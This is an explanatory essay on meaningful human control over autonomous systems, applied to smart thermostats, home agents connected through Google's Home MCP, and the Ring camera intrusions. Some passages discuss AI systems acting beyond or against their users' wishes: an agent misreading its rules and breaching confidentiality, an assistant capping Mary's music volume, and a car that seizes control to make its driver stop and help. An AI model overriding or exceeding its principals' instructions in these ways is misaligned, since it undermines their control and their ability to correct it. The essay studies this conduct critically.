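# Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems, and Value Sensitive Design as a Way to Build It In

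## What can a smart home system decide by itself?

A smart home system consists of connected household devices and the software and remote services that run them. The devices include thermostats, lights, locks, cameras, garden sprinklers and water heaters. The software may run on the device itself, in a phone app, on a hub in the home or on a company's servers. Some of this equipment only replaces a wall switch with a phone. Much of the newer equipment also acts without being asked, for example by lowering the heating once the house is empty or closing the water main when a pipe seems to have burst.

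As machines take on such tasks, people might want to keep what philosophers call meaningful human control, which is enough control for a system to follow the relevant human reasons and for someone to be properly answerable for what it does. Value sensitive design, which examines human values throughout a technology's development, is one way for engineers to build that control in. Both ideas are hard to judge without knowing which decisions a household device makes and which it leaves to people.

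### From a cold room to a lit boiler

A living room is at 18 °C on a winter evening. If its only heating is an electric heater with a switch, a resident who feels cold turns the heater on and turns it off once warm. This is direct control, in which a person operates the device step by step.

A plain thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. The resident turns a dial to 20 °C, which becomes the setpoint, the temperature the controller is meant to hold. A sensor measures the air temperature. If the reading is below the setpoint by more than a small margin, say half a degree, the controller closes a switch that signals the boiler to start. The boiler's own electronics then start the pump and light the burner, unless a safety control blocks them, for instance because the water pressure is too low. When the room has warmed a little past 20 °C, the controller opens the switch and the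 burner goes out. Without the margin, the boiler would start and stop every few minutes.

A resident no longer lights the boiler's burner by hand, but has supervisory control over it, which means that the system operates the boiler while a person watches and can intervene. The same resident still has direct control over the setpoint. Because control differs between parts of a heating system, the system can't usefully be called automatic or manual as a whole. It is more useful to identify which values the resident no longer sets by hand when a smarter thermostat is installed.

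A scheduled thermostat stores a list of times and setpoints, perhaps 20 °C from 17:00 and 16 °C from 22:30. At 17:00 the controller switches to the new setpoint and otherwise works as before. The resident chose every value, though possibly months ago, when the household left for work at eight. Schedules are tedious to enter, and manufacturers keep trying to make this quicker. An update that Google released on 25 November 2026 lets owners of two Nest thermostat models copy one day's temperatures to several other days, according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026). One edit can now set the heating for a week, and any mistake in it is copied to the other days too.

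A learning thermostat sets its own schedule, using past adjustments and sensors that detect whether anyone is home. According to Android Authority's *Aqara’s new thermostat wants to run your entire smart home*, most smart thermostats still need residents to tell them when they are home, away or too warm, though newer models such as Google's Nest Learning Thermostat are exceptions. The article reviews the Aqara W200, which has a radar sensor that detects whether a person is present and can cut energy use when the room empties. The W200 also uses Apple's Adaptive Temperature, which adjusts the heating to the household's routines, and Apple's Clean Energy Guidance, which shifts heating and cooling towards hours when the local electricity grid is cleaner.

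With that last function, the setpoint at five o'clock may be half a degree lower for a reason unrelated to the room or the people in it. Android Authority calls the resulting temperature changes barely noticeable but reports no measurements of them. If that description is right, the changes hardly bother residents, but residents are also unlikely to correct them.

A resident who does notice can turn the dial. On a learning thermostat this is an override, a person's change to a setting that the system chose. Under a fixed schedule, turning the dial only changes the resident's own earlier instruction. An override warms the room that evening, but the software may also use it to calculate later settings. If a resident turns up the heat one Thursday for a visiting grandparent, the system could start warming the house every Thursday evening.

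The last step is the home agent, software that interprets a resident's wishes and operates several devices. It is now often built on a language model. Suppose the resident says "it's freezing in here". A speaker picks up the words and a remote service turns them into text. The language model, which has a list of the rooms and devices and their current states, produces a command, for example to set the living-room thermostat to 21 °C. The platform passes the command to the thermostat, which compares its reading with the new setpoint and closes its switch exactly as the plain thermostat did. The new steps all come earlier, when the system derives a setpoint from a complaint that didn't mention a temperature.

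Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* gives the example of a user who tells Amazon's assistant Alexa+ that a room is too hot, and Alexa+ turns on the air conditioner. Amazon says that the assistant can also learn preferences and routines, recognise members of the household, and take account of the time of day and the user's location in the home. Any of these may affect the result, and a resident who hears only "OK" cannot tell which did.

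A system that interprets requests can also fail in ways that a dial cannot. Google's assistant, Gemini for Home, sometimes lost the context of a conversation, so it could mishandle "turn them on again" just after the user had asked for the lights to go off. Infobae lists this among the faults that Google fixed in November 2026. Earlier that month, Google changed how Gemini handles a request that fits several devices. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* that Gemini can now ask which device the user means, which takes a few seconds but lets the resident make the choice.

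### Water

Garden irrigation began with a clock that opens a valve at six in the morning for ten minutes, whether or not it has rained. Adding a rain sensor or a soil-moisture probe lets the controller skip a watering. Weather-based controllers use local weather data to estimate how much water the soil has lost to evaporation and to the plants, and calculate the watering time from that. The owner enters the type of plant and soil once and may never look at the settings again. An error in those settings takes weeks to show up as a brown lawn or a large water bill.

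A leak-detecting shut-off valve sits on the main supply pipe next to a flow meter. If water runs faster than a set limit, or continuously for longer than a set time, a motor closes the valve. Some models base the limits on the household's usual water use. The valve cuts off someone filling a paddling pool if the limits are too tight, but lets the kitchen flood if they are too loose. It is most useful when nobody is home, so it has to act first and notify the owner afterwards. The owner supervises it only by reading a message on a phone and deciding whether to reopen the valve.

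Water heaters follow the same steps as room heating, with a sensor in the tank, a setpoint, and a switch for the burner or heating element. A scheduled heater warms the tank when electricity is cheap, and a more advanced one predicts when the household will want showers. *Legionella* bacteria can grow in lukewarm stored water, so a resident who turns the tank down to save money may create a health risk without knowing it. A controller that refuses the lower setting would be following a reason that the resident has but may not know about.

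People notice a heating problem when the room gets cold. They don't feel a water tank cooling or a flower bed drying out, so for water the household depends on what the device reports.

### The parties behind the device

The resident is only one of several parties who can affect whether the boiler lights at five o'clock.

| Party | What it can change in the heating decision |
|---|---|
| Resident | The setpoint and schedule, any override, and which outside software has access |
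| Installer | The wiring, the type of heating the thermostat expects, and often the highest and lowest permitted temperatures |
| Manufacturer | The control software in the device, its default settings and its method of learning |
| Platform company | The app and voice assistant, the route that commands take, and the actions open to outside agents |
| Utility | The price of energy by the hour and, in homes that have enrolled, the setpoint during demand response |
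| Landlord | The choice of device and, in some rented homes, the main account |

Demand response means changing household energy use when the grid is strained or power is costly, and some utilities do it by adjusting thermostats remotely. The installer's influence is the easiest to overlook, because the installer usually finishes in an afternoon and the settings they chose are in a menu that residents never open.

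Manufacturers and platform companies keep their influence over a smart home system after it is sold. Google (2026) states in its release notes for Google Home that it issues new capabilities and fixes every couple of weeks, and that some take time to reach everyone. Two neighbours with the same thermostat and the same version of the app may therefore have systems that behave differently. Google also states that it produces the notes with the help of its language model, Gemini, and that they may need correction. A resident who checks this official record to find out why the heating changed may therefore find errors in it.

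The platform company's position has grown with the number of devices it can reach. In 2024, when Google opened its programming interfaces to outside developers, its post *Home APIs enabling all developers to build for the home* put the number at 600 million. Google now reports more than 750 million. Both figures count compatible devices, so a light bulb counts the same as a boiler control, and they do not show how many homes let software choose their settings. Under the terms in the 2024 post, users must explicitly grant an app access to their home and devices, and can revoke it at any time.

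### What is on the market in late 2026

Google now runs its own home agent and also lets other companies' agents control the home. Its own agent, Gemini for Home, was still in early access in November 2026. An upgrade that spring let the voice assistant handle complex commands with several steps, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Spring 2026 Update Arrives With Gemini 3.1, New Camera Capabilities* (2026). Outside agents connect through Home MCP, which Google announced on 16 September. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI programs to outside data and tools. Google's developer page *What's new* describes Home MCP as a way for personal agents to interact with the home "safely". *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home* (Li, 2026) reports that any agent that supports the standard can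 use Home MCP, including Anthropic's Claude and the personal agent OpenClaw.

An authorised agent can see which rooms and devices a home has, read their current and past states and a log of events, and operate compatible devices. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* adds that the account holder must approve the connection, and that Google blocks agents from unlocking doors, opening garage doors and disarming alarms. Those limits protect against intruders. Tom's Guide does not list heating among the blocked actions, although an unheated house in freezing weather can seriously harm its occupants.

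Few households can use this yet. According to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*, Home MCP is open only to early-access users in the United States who pay $20 a month for Google's highest home subscription, and they must first set up a project on Google's cloud service. The article also quotes Google's warning that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior". Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* reports that experts have criticised the protocol because it does not enforce authentication. Google's approval step partly addresses that criticism for its own service, but it does not protect against an approved agent that misreads its instructions.

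The most consequential change came in November, when Google let outside agents create and update household automations, the standing rules that run a home. Keverenge and TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) both report it. Until then, an agent could only send a thermostat single commands, and the resident who had asked was probably still in the room. An automation keeps running after the conversation ends, so a household may find its heating dropping at ten every night under a rule that nobody in the house wrote. This works like an old scheduled thermostat, except that residents may not remember the schedule because they never entered it.

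Smaller platforms are doing similar things. Homey, which makes a home hub, lets ChatGPT and Claude connect to it, though it concedes that the technology is "still very new". *Homey's latest update lets ChatGPT build your smart home for you* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can also build automations there. Home Assistant, an open-source platform that many enthusiasts run on their own hardware, has an MCP server too. According to Shivam, Home Assistant's users choose which devices an agent may access, whereas Google sets the restrictions for everyone. But Home Assistant's documentation page *Model Context Protocol* describes several sets of tools for agents. The "Device control" set reaches only the devices that the user has exposed, while another set can read every device, log and history, and perform any action. By default the agent may use all the sets, so owners who want to limit it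 to chosen devices have to change the settings.

Amazon and Samsung run the agent themselves. Shivam describes Alexa+ as the main agent through which Amazon coordinates its services and connected devices. Samsung divides the work among its appliances, its assistant Bixby and its SmartThings platform, which the company says can learn habits and automate tasks. Some appliances adjust their behaviour to information such as the owner's sleep patterns. These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and they contain little information about how often a resident would agree with the adjustments.

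The Aqara W200, a thermostat that responds to household routines and to the grid, is on sale in North America for $159.99 and works with most furnaces, heat pumps and boilers there. Resideo, which makes Honeywell Home thermostats, plans to add the same two Apple functions to three existing models through a software update in early 2027, according to Wilmot (2026) in *Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature is coming to Honeywell Home's smart thermostats*. Owners will not need new hardware or an installer. A thermostat bought to follow a schedule will then be able to depart from it based on the household's habits and the state of the grid.

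## When is human control over an autonomous system meaningful?

When a thermostat departs from its schedule, a resident can turn the dial, and so has some control over the heating. Whether that is enough depends on what the control is for. Philosophers first worked out an answer for autonomous weapons, where control was meant to ensure that someone could fairly be held responsible for a death.

### Why a person in the loop may not be in control

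An autonomous weapon is a robot that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In the 2010s, critics objected that such weapons could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, that it was wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person dies, and that after an unlawful killing there might be nobody whom a court could fairly blame, a problem that philosophers call a responsibility gap. The campaign group Article 36 responded with the principle of meaningful human control, under which people rather than computers stay in control of lethal force and so remain morally responsible for it. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, although nobody had explained in detail what "meaningful" meant.

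In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply a missing theory of meaningful human control. They argue that the usual safeguard, a person "in the loop" who approves the machine's actions or can stop them, may not provide such control. The person may influence only a minor part of the process, or have too little information or too few options, as when the job amounts to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person may also misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond well under pressure. Declaring such a person responsible solves little, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court would struggle to convict an operator who lacked these, and a conviction would be unfair.

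### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory from the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action that has causes like any other event, provided that the person controls it in the right way. Some other philosophers hold that people are responsible only if their choices escape ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on that special power, which no machine has, handing any decision to a machine would seem to destroy responsibility.

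In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the right kind of control "guidance control". They set two requirements for the "mechanism" behind an action, meaning the decision process that leads to it.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. It has to enable the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and lead the person to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help. He accepts that he ought to go out, and he could safely, but the phobia keeps him indoors. His mechanism doesn't lead him to act on a reason he recognises, so he lacks guidance control.

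The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves believing, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement, because they know the method is random and cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person does not meet it, because even if their behaviour responds to reasons, those reasons are another person's.

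### The tracking and tracing conditions

Fischer and Ravizza studied decisions inside a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone, its software, its operators and their procedures must together satisfy a version of both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their version of responsiveness to reasons the tracking condition, and their version of ownership the tracing condition.

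The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that people know something only if their belief would change with the facts. Where P is a possible fact and M is the method used to find out about it, M tracks P if two statements hold:

- if P were true, M would indicate that P;
- if P were false, M would not indicate that P.

A record of good results doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies. It gave correct answers, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software was responding to the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To judge whether a system tracks the right thing, we need to know what it would do if the circumstances were different.

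Human control over an autonomous system is meaningful only if the system tracks both the facts of the situation and people's reasons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these world-tracking and reason-tracking, and lists changing instructions among the things a system must respond to. The tracking condition, as originally worded, requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many layers of software and machinery lie between a person and the final effect.

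A system can satisfy the condition by tracking the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators instead of those of the person using it. The reasons can also be bad ones. Suppose a commander knowingly launches a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and it carries out the unlawful attack she wanted. The weapon was under meaningful human control, which is why she is culpable. Meeting the theory's conditions means that someone can properly answer for a system's behaviour, even if the system does great harm.

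Tracing is an older idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. Extending this idea to machines means tracing an outcome through several people. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow the right response in an emergency. If the pilot did this and a hidden fault still causes an accident, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors the pilot relied on. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

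To satisfy the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must:

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or otherwise judge them for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody trained them properly. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

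Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions as design requirements, in keeping with value sensitive design, and the design work can extend beyond the machine. A self-driving car that responds poorly to cyclists might still satisfy the tracking condition on roads where cyclists have separate lanes. Training and licensing can help satisfy the tracing condition by giving drivers the understanding they lack.

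### Proximal and distal reasons

An engineer cannot build a system to respond to "the relevant reasons" without knowing what they are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are immediate intentions, which are simple and close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons are longer-term aims, which are more complex and affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. For example, when a car steers right, the driver's intention to turn right is a proximal reason for the movement. Her plan to go home, her wish to get to bed early, and her aim of doing well at work the next day also explain the movement, but they are more distal.

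Only the order of reasons on the scale matters, so a person on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater acts on a proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

The scale also extends beyond one person's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio follow the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in counting rules and norms as reasons for action, since these coordinate people's intentions much as plans do. On this view, a speed limit expresses a government's reason, and a car designed to obey it is partly under that government's control. Companies and whole societies can have control in the same way. This account is useful for explaining how rules come to guide machines, but a state cannot satisfy the tracing condition, which requires an individual human with the right understanding, so a law can give a system a reason to follow without providing anyone to answer for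 the result.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode cars, which a person can drive or leave to drive themselves. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. Judged by proximal reasons alone, the car was under his control, because it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not respond to that more distal reason. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it was not designed to detect that he could not intervene, or to slow down and stop once he had ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided that it makes a system respond better to what people want overall.

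Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule for conflicts between reasons, in which the car follows a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it. In their fictional example, a tired driver, John, wants to pass the scene of an accident without stopping. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue ranks above his plans. They present this as one possible policy and accept that reasonable people may prefer another. The example is still awkward for the theory, because the car may well be under meaningful human control even though John is not the one who has that control.

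### Four properties for developers

By 2021 researchers had applied the idea to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and, in work by Steven Umbrello, smart home systems, but developers still had little practical guidance. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that a system should have to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, developed the properties through rounds of structured brainstorming. They illustrated the properties with two scenarios, an automated car that its driver must supervise and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews, but did not test them on a working system.

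Carmakers define an operational design domain, the road, traffic and weather conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to add a moral operational design domain, the situations in which a system ought or ought not to operate. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. For the car, the relevant moral reasons include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. For the hiring program, they include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. Software can enforce some limits, for example by keeping a vehicle inside a mapped area. Moral limits remain blurred, so people have to decide when a system may go beyond them and whether to use it at all.

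The people and the software need **compatible representations** of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software assigns control to the driver, nobody is driving. An employer and a job applicant may understand "teamwork" differently, and hiring software may reduce it to a pattern of words and facial expressions. These representations go out of date as people's reasons change, so the system needs a way to update them.

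**Ability and authority.** People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. In symbols:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver whose car warns them only at the last second still has authority over the car but cannot use it. A manager who approves a hiring program's list without assessing any of the candidates has the same problem.

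**Links between actions and responsible people.** These links run in both directions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software carries it out much later. An investigator should also be able to work back from an outcome to the human decisions that led to it. That requires logs and design records, and it becomes difficult when many people and devices contribute to one result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires a person with the right understanding but no documented trail.

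In their view, a system must have all four properties to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having them may not be sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and they do not specify how much of each is needed. The ordering of responsibility, authority and ability is probably the most useful part, because it gives a clear objection to a common practice. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe carmakers that know the limits of their driving systems and of the drivers, yet use terms and conditions to make those drivers responsible.

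### Which kind of reason?

The phrase "relevant reasons" can refer to motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person knows it. Someone who is mistaken can have one without the other. For example, a woman who drives to a hospital because she believes her father is there has a motivating reason for the trip, but no normative reason to make it if he went home an hour ago.

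Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons largely in terms of intentions and plans, which suggests motivating reasons, whereas guidance control suggests normative ones. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, such as a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. If guidance control justifies the tracking condition, then systems should track normative reasons, both proximal and distal.

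That reading makes it harder to say who is in control. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, moral reasons don't belong to anyone in particular. If an action would reduce suffering, that is as much a reason for the designer as for the user. A system that tracks such reasons tracks everybody's, so we cannot tell from its behaviour who controls it. Defenders of the theory could reject those moral theories, or return to motivating reasons and lose the support of guidance control. The option that gives up the least is to use the tracking condition only to judge whether a system behaves as it should, and the tracing condition to decide who is responsible.

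A car that tracks the facts might rightly refuse to take the woman to the hospital, but someone has to decide in advance which facts count and when they outweigh what a person has asked for. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracking is not value neutral, which is especially clear in the choice of normative reasons, because the people who build the system may substitute their own judgement for the user's.

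### Must a person take each critical decision?

Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell defend a simpler and stricter standard for weapons, under which a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Roorda takes almost the opposite view, arguing that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Commanders who use it anywhere else are, in his view, clearly to blame.

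Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law on that battlefield, its resistance to tampering, its operators' training and the chances of switching it off in time. A general may be unable to judge all this even if a procedure requires it. They also agree with the critics that the robots of 2018 should not start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings.

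Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, compare two definitions. Robert Sparrow, an opponent of autonomous weapons, defines control as the ability to influence an outcome causally and directly. Johannes Himmelreich says that a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur if they did not give that order. Designers who accept Sparrow's definition have to keep a person operating the weapon, while those who accept Himmelreich's have to show that the weapon reliably does what it is ordered to do.

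Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven suggest choosing the definition of meaningful human control that best serves the purpose of having the concept. If the purpose is to hold people responsible fairly, requiring a near-time decision, as Asaro and O'Connell do, does not guarantee it either. An operator who approves each attack by reflex, using information they cannot check, satisfies the rule but may understand very little of what they approve. An advantage of the rule is that an inspector can easily check whether someone pressed the button.

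A compromise is to vary the required human control with the situation. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes such a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini, in which a weapon's mission, location and way of operating determine how a person must be involved. Depending on the case, the person sets limits beforehand, watches throughout and intervenes when necessary, or controls every critical event. This seems sensible for any system that makes many trivial decisions and a few grave ones, though somebody still has to sort the decisions correctly.

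Cummings objects that the search for human control may be misguided. People make mistakes when they work with automation, and machines outperform them at some tasks, so she would certify good machines to do those tasks. Calvert replies that certification fits the theory because the certifier is a human in the chain of control. This reply is partly convincing, but if a distant certifier's understanding is enough to satisfy the tracing condition, few regulated products will ever fail it.

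AI agents make the near-time rule harder still to apply. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the leader of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and turning down minor requests. If she approves every action, she gains nothing from the agent. If she only reviews general patterns later, she may discover a breach of confidentiality after the harm has been done.

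Baum and colleagues propose exercising more of the control beforehand. The research leader writes a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints and values, together with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. They regard this as a way to track distal reasons. A human assistant picks up such reasons through training and conversation, and can say why a rule matters. An AI agent cannot be relied on to do either, so the person in charge has to write the reasons down.

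Baum and colleagues also hold that the user is answerable for what the agent does, whether or not she is at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability, because nobody can foresee every way in which an agent may misread an agenda. Baum and colleagues list failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility falls differently for each. The conflict is smaller if being answerable means owing others an explanation rather than deserving blame. But even to explain what happened, the user would need records that she can understand.

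### Can anyone measure it?

Calvert's framework is meant to make the theory usable in any field. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about which related concepts to include, and derived nine principles. Most restate or extend ideas from the theory, such as tracking, tracing and the difference between proximal and distal influence. One addition is redundancy, a backup for when control fails.

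The framework arranges the parties by their distance from the technology. The user, the machine and any remote supervisor are closest. Designers, manufacturers, those who train users, and the machine's surroundings come next. Governments, regulators and society are furthest away. An assessor asks how each party can influence the system, whether it has the knowledge and ability to do so, and how it can correct problems. Some corrections are deliberate and come from outside, such as a software update or a training course. Others happen as the user or the machine learns from experience.

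The result is a diagram of who can influence what, without a score. Calvert and colleagues had earlier scored the tracing condition in automated driving by rating how far each person in the chain could exert meaningful control. Tracing is suited to scoring because an assessor can examine people's knowledge, skills and position. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture. For every new system, the framework's users first have to define the human reasons that the system should follow and then validate them.

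*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of drivers' behaviour in partially automated cars with questionnaires and qualitative findings to examine how the objective measures relate to drivers' experience of control. In one arrangement, the driver takes control by turning the steering wheel with enough force. Drivers' experience is relevant evidence, but it can mislead, because a driver who overestimates a car's abilities may feel entirely in control of it.

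*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an interview study that applied the tracking and tracing conditions to 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions. It proposes similar interviews about software agents, including a question about when people believe human approval is necessary, but acknowledges that no strong evidence supports this practice. It defines tracking by the justified reasons and expectations of the people affected by a system, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about the people who design and deploy it. This difference affects measurement, because a car could follow its driver's reasons perfectly without meeting the justified expectations of nearby pedestrians.

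Nozick's two statements suggest a more direct test of tracking. An engineer could change one fact or instruction in a simulation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. But the engineer would need a list of reasons beforehand to judge how the behaviour should change. Using different lists in the same test, one engineer could pass John's car for stopping at the accident while another failed it for ignoring its driver.

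## What would meaningful control over a thermostat or home assistant require?

Household devices rarely make decisions as grave as a weapon's, but they raise a similar problem because their software acts on people's behalf for reasons someone else chose. In *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, Umbrello (2020) applied the theory to the home, using Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's work on dual-mode cars as a model.

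### From a voice command to wider reasons

Umbrello argues that getting a smart home device to obey commands is not enough for meaningful control. A resident can tell a smart speaker to dim the lights, by voice or through an app, without being able to understand why the device responds as it does. Without that understanding, the resident cannot satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

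A designer, or even a help-desk worker, may understand how a device works when its owner does not. If the device follows those people's reasons and they are responsible for its behavior, it is under meaningful human control, although the owner does not have that control.

A traditional thermostat responds only to proximal reasons, through its dial. If the owner rushes out and forgets to turn it down, it goes on heating an empty house, against her longer-term plan to use less energy. An automatic thermostat that detects her absence can turn the heat down in line with that plan. Umbrello also includes legal requirements among the reasons a device can follow, such as European rules that limit appliances to half a watt on standby. Like Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, he concludes that an automatic thermostat can be under more meaningful control than a traditional one, even though people operate it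 less.

Umbrello also holds that a fully autonomous assistant could, in principle, be under meaningful control even if nobody could intervene while it ran, provided that it followed people's reasons precisely and transparently. This is the weakest step in his argument for real homes. An override is often the only way to tell a thermostat that someone has a headache or an unexpected guest. Without one, the thermostat would respond to fewer of the resident's reasons, so today's devices need an override even on his theory.

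### Broccoli and loud music

Umbrello applies the theory to a fictional woman, Mary, who fills her small city flat with smart devices. Each needs its own app, account and settings, and managing them is hardly more convenient than doing the chores herself. So she buys a digital assistant that runs all the devices and learns her habits. One day a credit card bill shocks her, because the assistant has bought three times as much broccoli as usual.

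Mary may have been eating more broccoli, and the assistant saved her money by buying as much as she could eat before it spoiled. This would be a proximal reason. Or she may have registered for a diet plan in her fitness app, and the assistant shopped for the plan, which would be a distal reason. Umbrello says the assistant seems to satisfy the tracking condition in both cases.

That is too generous, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any purchase afterwards. To know whether the assistant was following the diet plan, we would need to know whether it would have bought less broccoli if Mary had cancelled the plan. Her shock at the bill also suggests that she had another reason, her budget, which the assistant did not follow. Umbrello does not say that the purchase was under meaningful control, only that it would be under more control if the assistant gave its reasons. That would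 help Mary, who could reply that she gave up the diet last week, or that friends had come to stay and eaten most of the broccoli.

In the second example, Mary asks the assistant to play her music at full volume late in the evening, but it raises the volume only to 40%. A local rule limits noise after 11 p.m., and the designers programmed the assistant to comply with it. Umbrello accepts that the assistant only partly follows Mary's immediate wish, but argues that it can still satisfy the tracking condition because it follows the more distal reasons of the state and the designers.

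This depends on how well the 40% limit matches the purpose of the rule, which is to let the neighbours sleep. On a large speaker by a thin wall, 40% may still wake them. If Mary is wearing headphones, the limit is unnecessary. An assistant that responds only to the clock and a volume setting acts in line with the reason for the rule in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. The legislature also cannot answer for the 40% figure, because a designer chose it. To satisfy the tracing condition, that designer or a colleague would have to know how crude the limit is and accept responsibility for it.

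### The hacked Ring camera

Umbrello's third case is real. In July 2019 John Baker Orange, of Alabama, bought an internet-connected camera from Ring, a home security company that Amazon owns. According to his lawsuit, a stranger later spoke through the camera, commenting on his children as they played basketball in front of the house. In a similar incident in Texas, someone demanded a ransom of $350,000 in bitcoin from a couple. The lawsuit blamed Ring for not implementing two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, and for not pushing customers to choose strong passwords.

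Orange apparently did not understand that a stranger could get into the camera this way, and he may never have heard of two-factor login. Ring's failure to stress login security could have led him to think there was nothing to worry about. Umbrello leaves open how to divide responsibility between Orange and Ring. On tracking, he points out that Orange wanted both to automate his home's security and to keep his family safe, and that the camera's design brought these aims into conflict. The camera did not prompt him to protect his account or alert him to unusual activity.

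Tracking failed because the camera accepted commands from anyone who entered the right password. That was usually the owner, so the camera appeared to respond to the owner's reasons, much as the software that responded to snow appeared to recognise wolves.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Ring in May 2023, and its complaint clarifies the question of responsibility. Intruders had tried passwords stolen from customers' other accounts or guessed them by automated trial and error. Nextgov's *FTC charges Ring over 'disregard' for customer data security* (2023) dates attacks to 2017, 2018 and 2019. According to the complaint, Ring's employees, outside researchers and journalists had all warned of the danger, but the company introduced measures such as multi-factor login only in 2019, and did so carelessly. Intruders got into the accounts, stored recordings or live video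 of about 55,000 US customers.

If these allegations are correct, people at Ring could have understood the risk before Orange bought his camera, and he bears much less of the responsibility than he does in Umbrello's analysis. The theory still faces a difficulty, because the tracing condition requires an individual who had the right understanding, and the FTC charged a company.

The complaint also alleges that any Ring employee or contractor could watch customers' private videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms over several months, until a colleague discovered it. Ring could not determine how many other employees had done something similar, because it lacked basic ways to monitor access. Umbrello's suggestion that the people behind a device may have the control its owner lacks should therefore include the condition that they can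 account for how they use that control.

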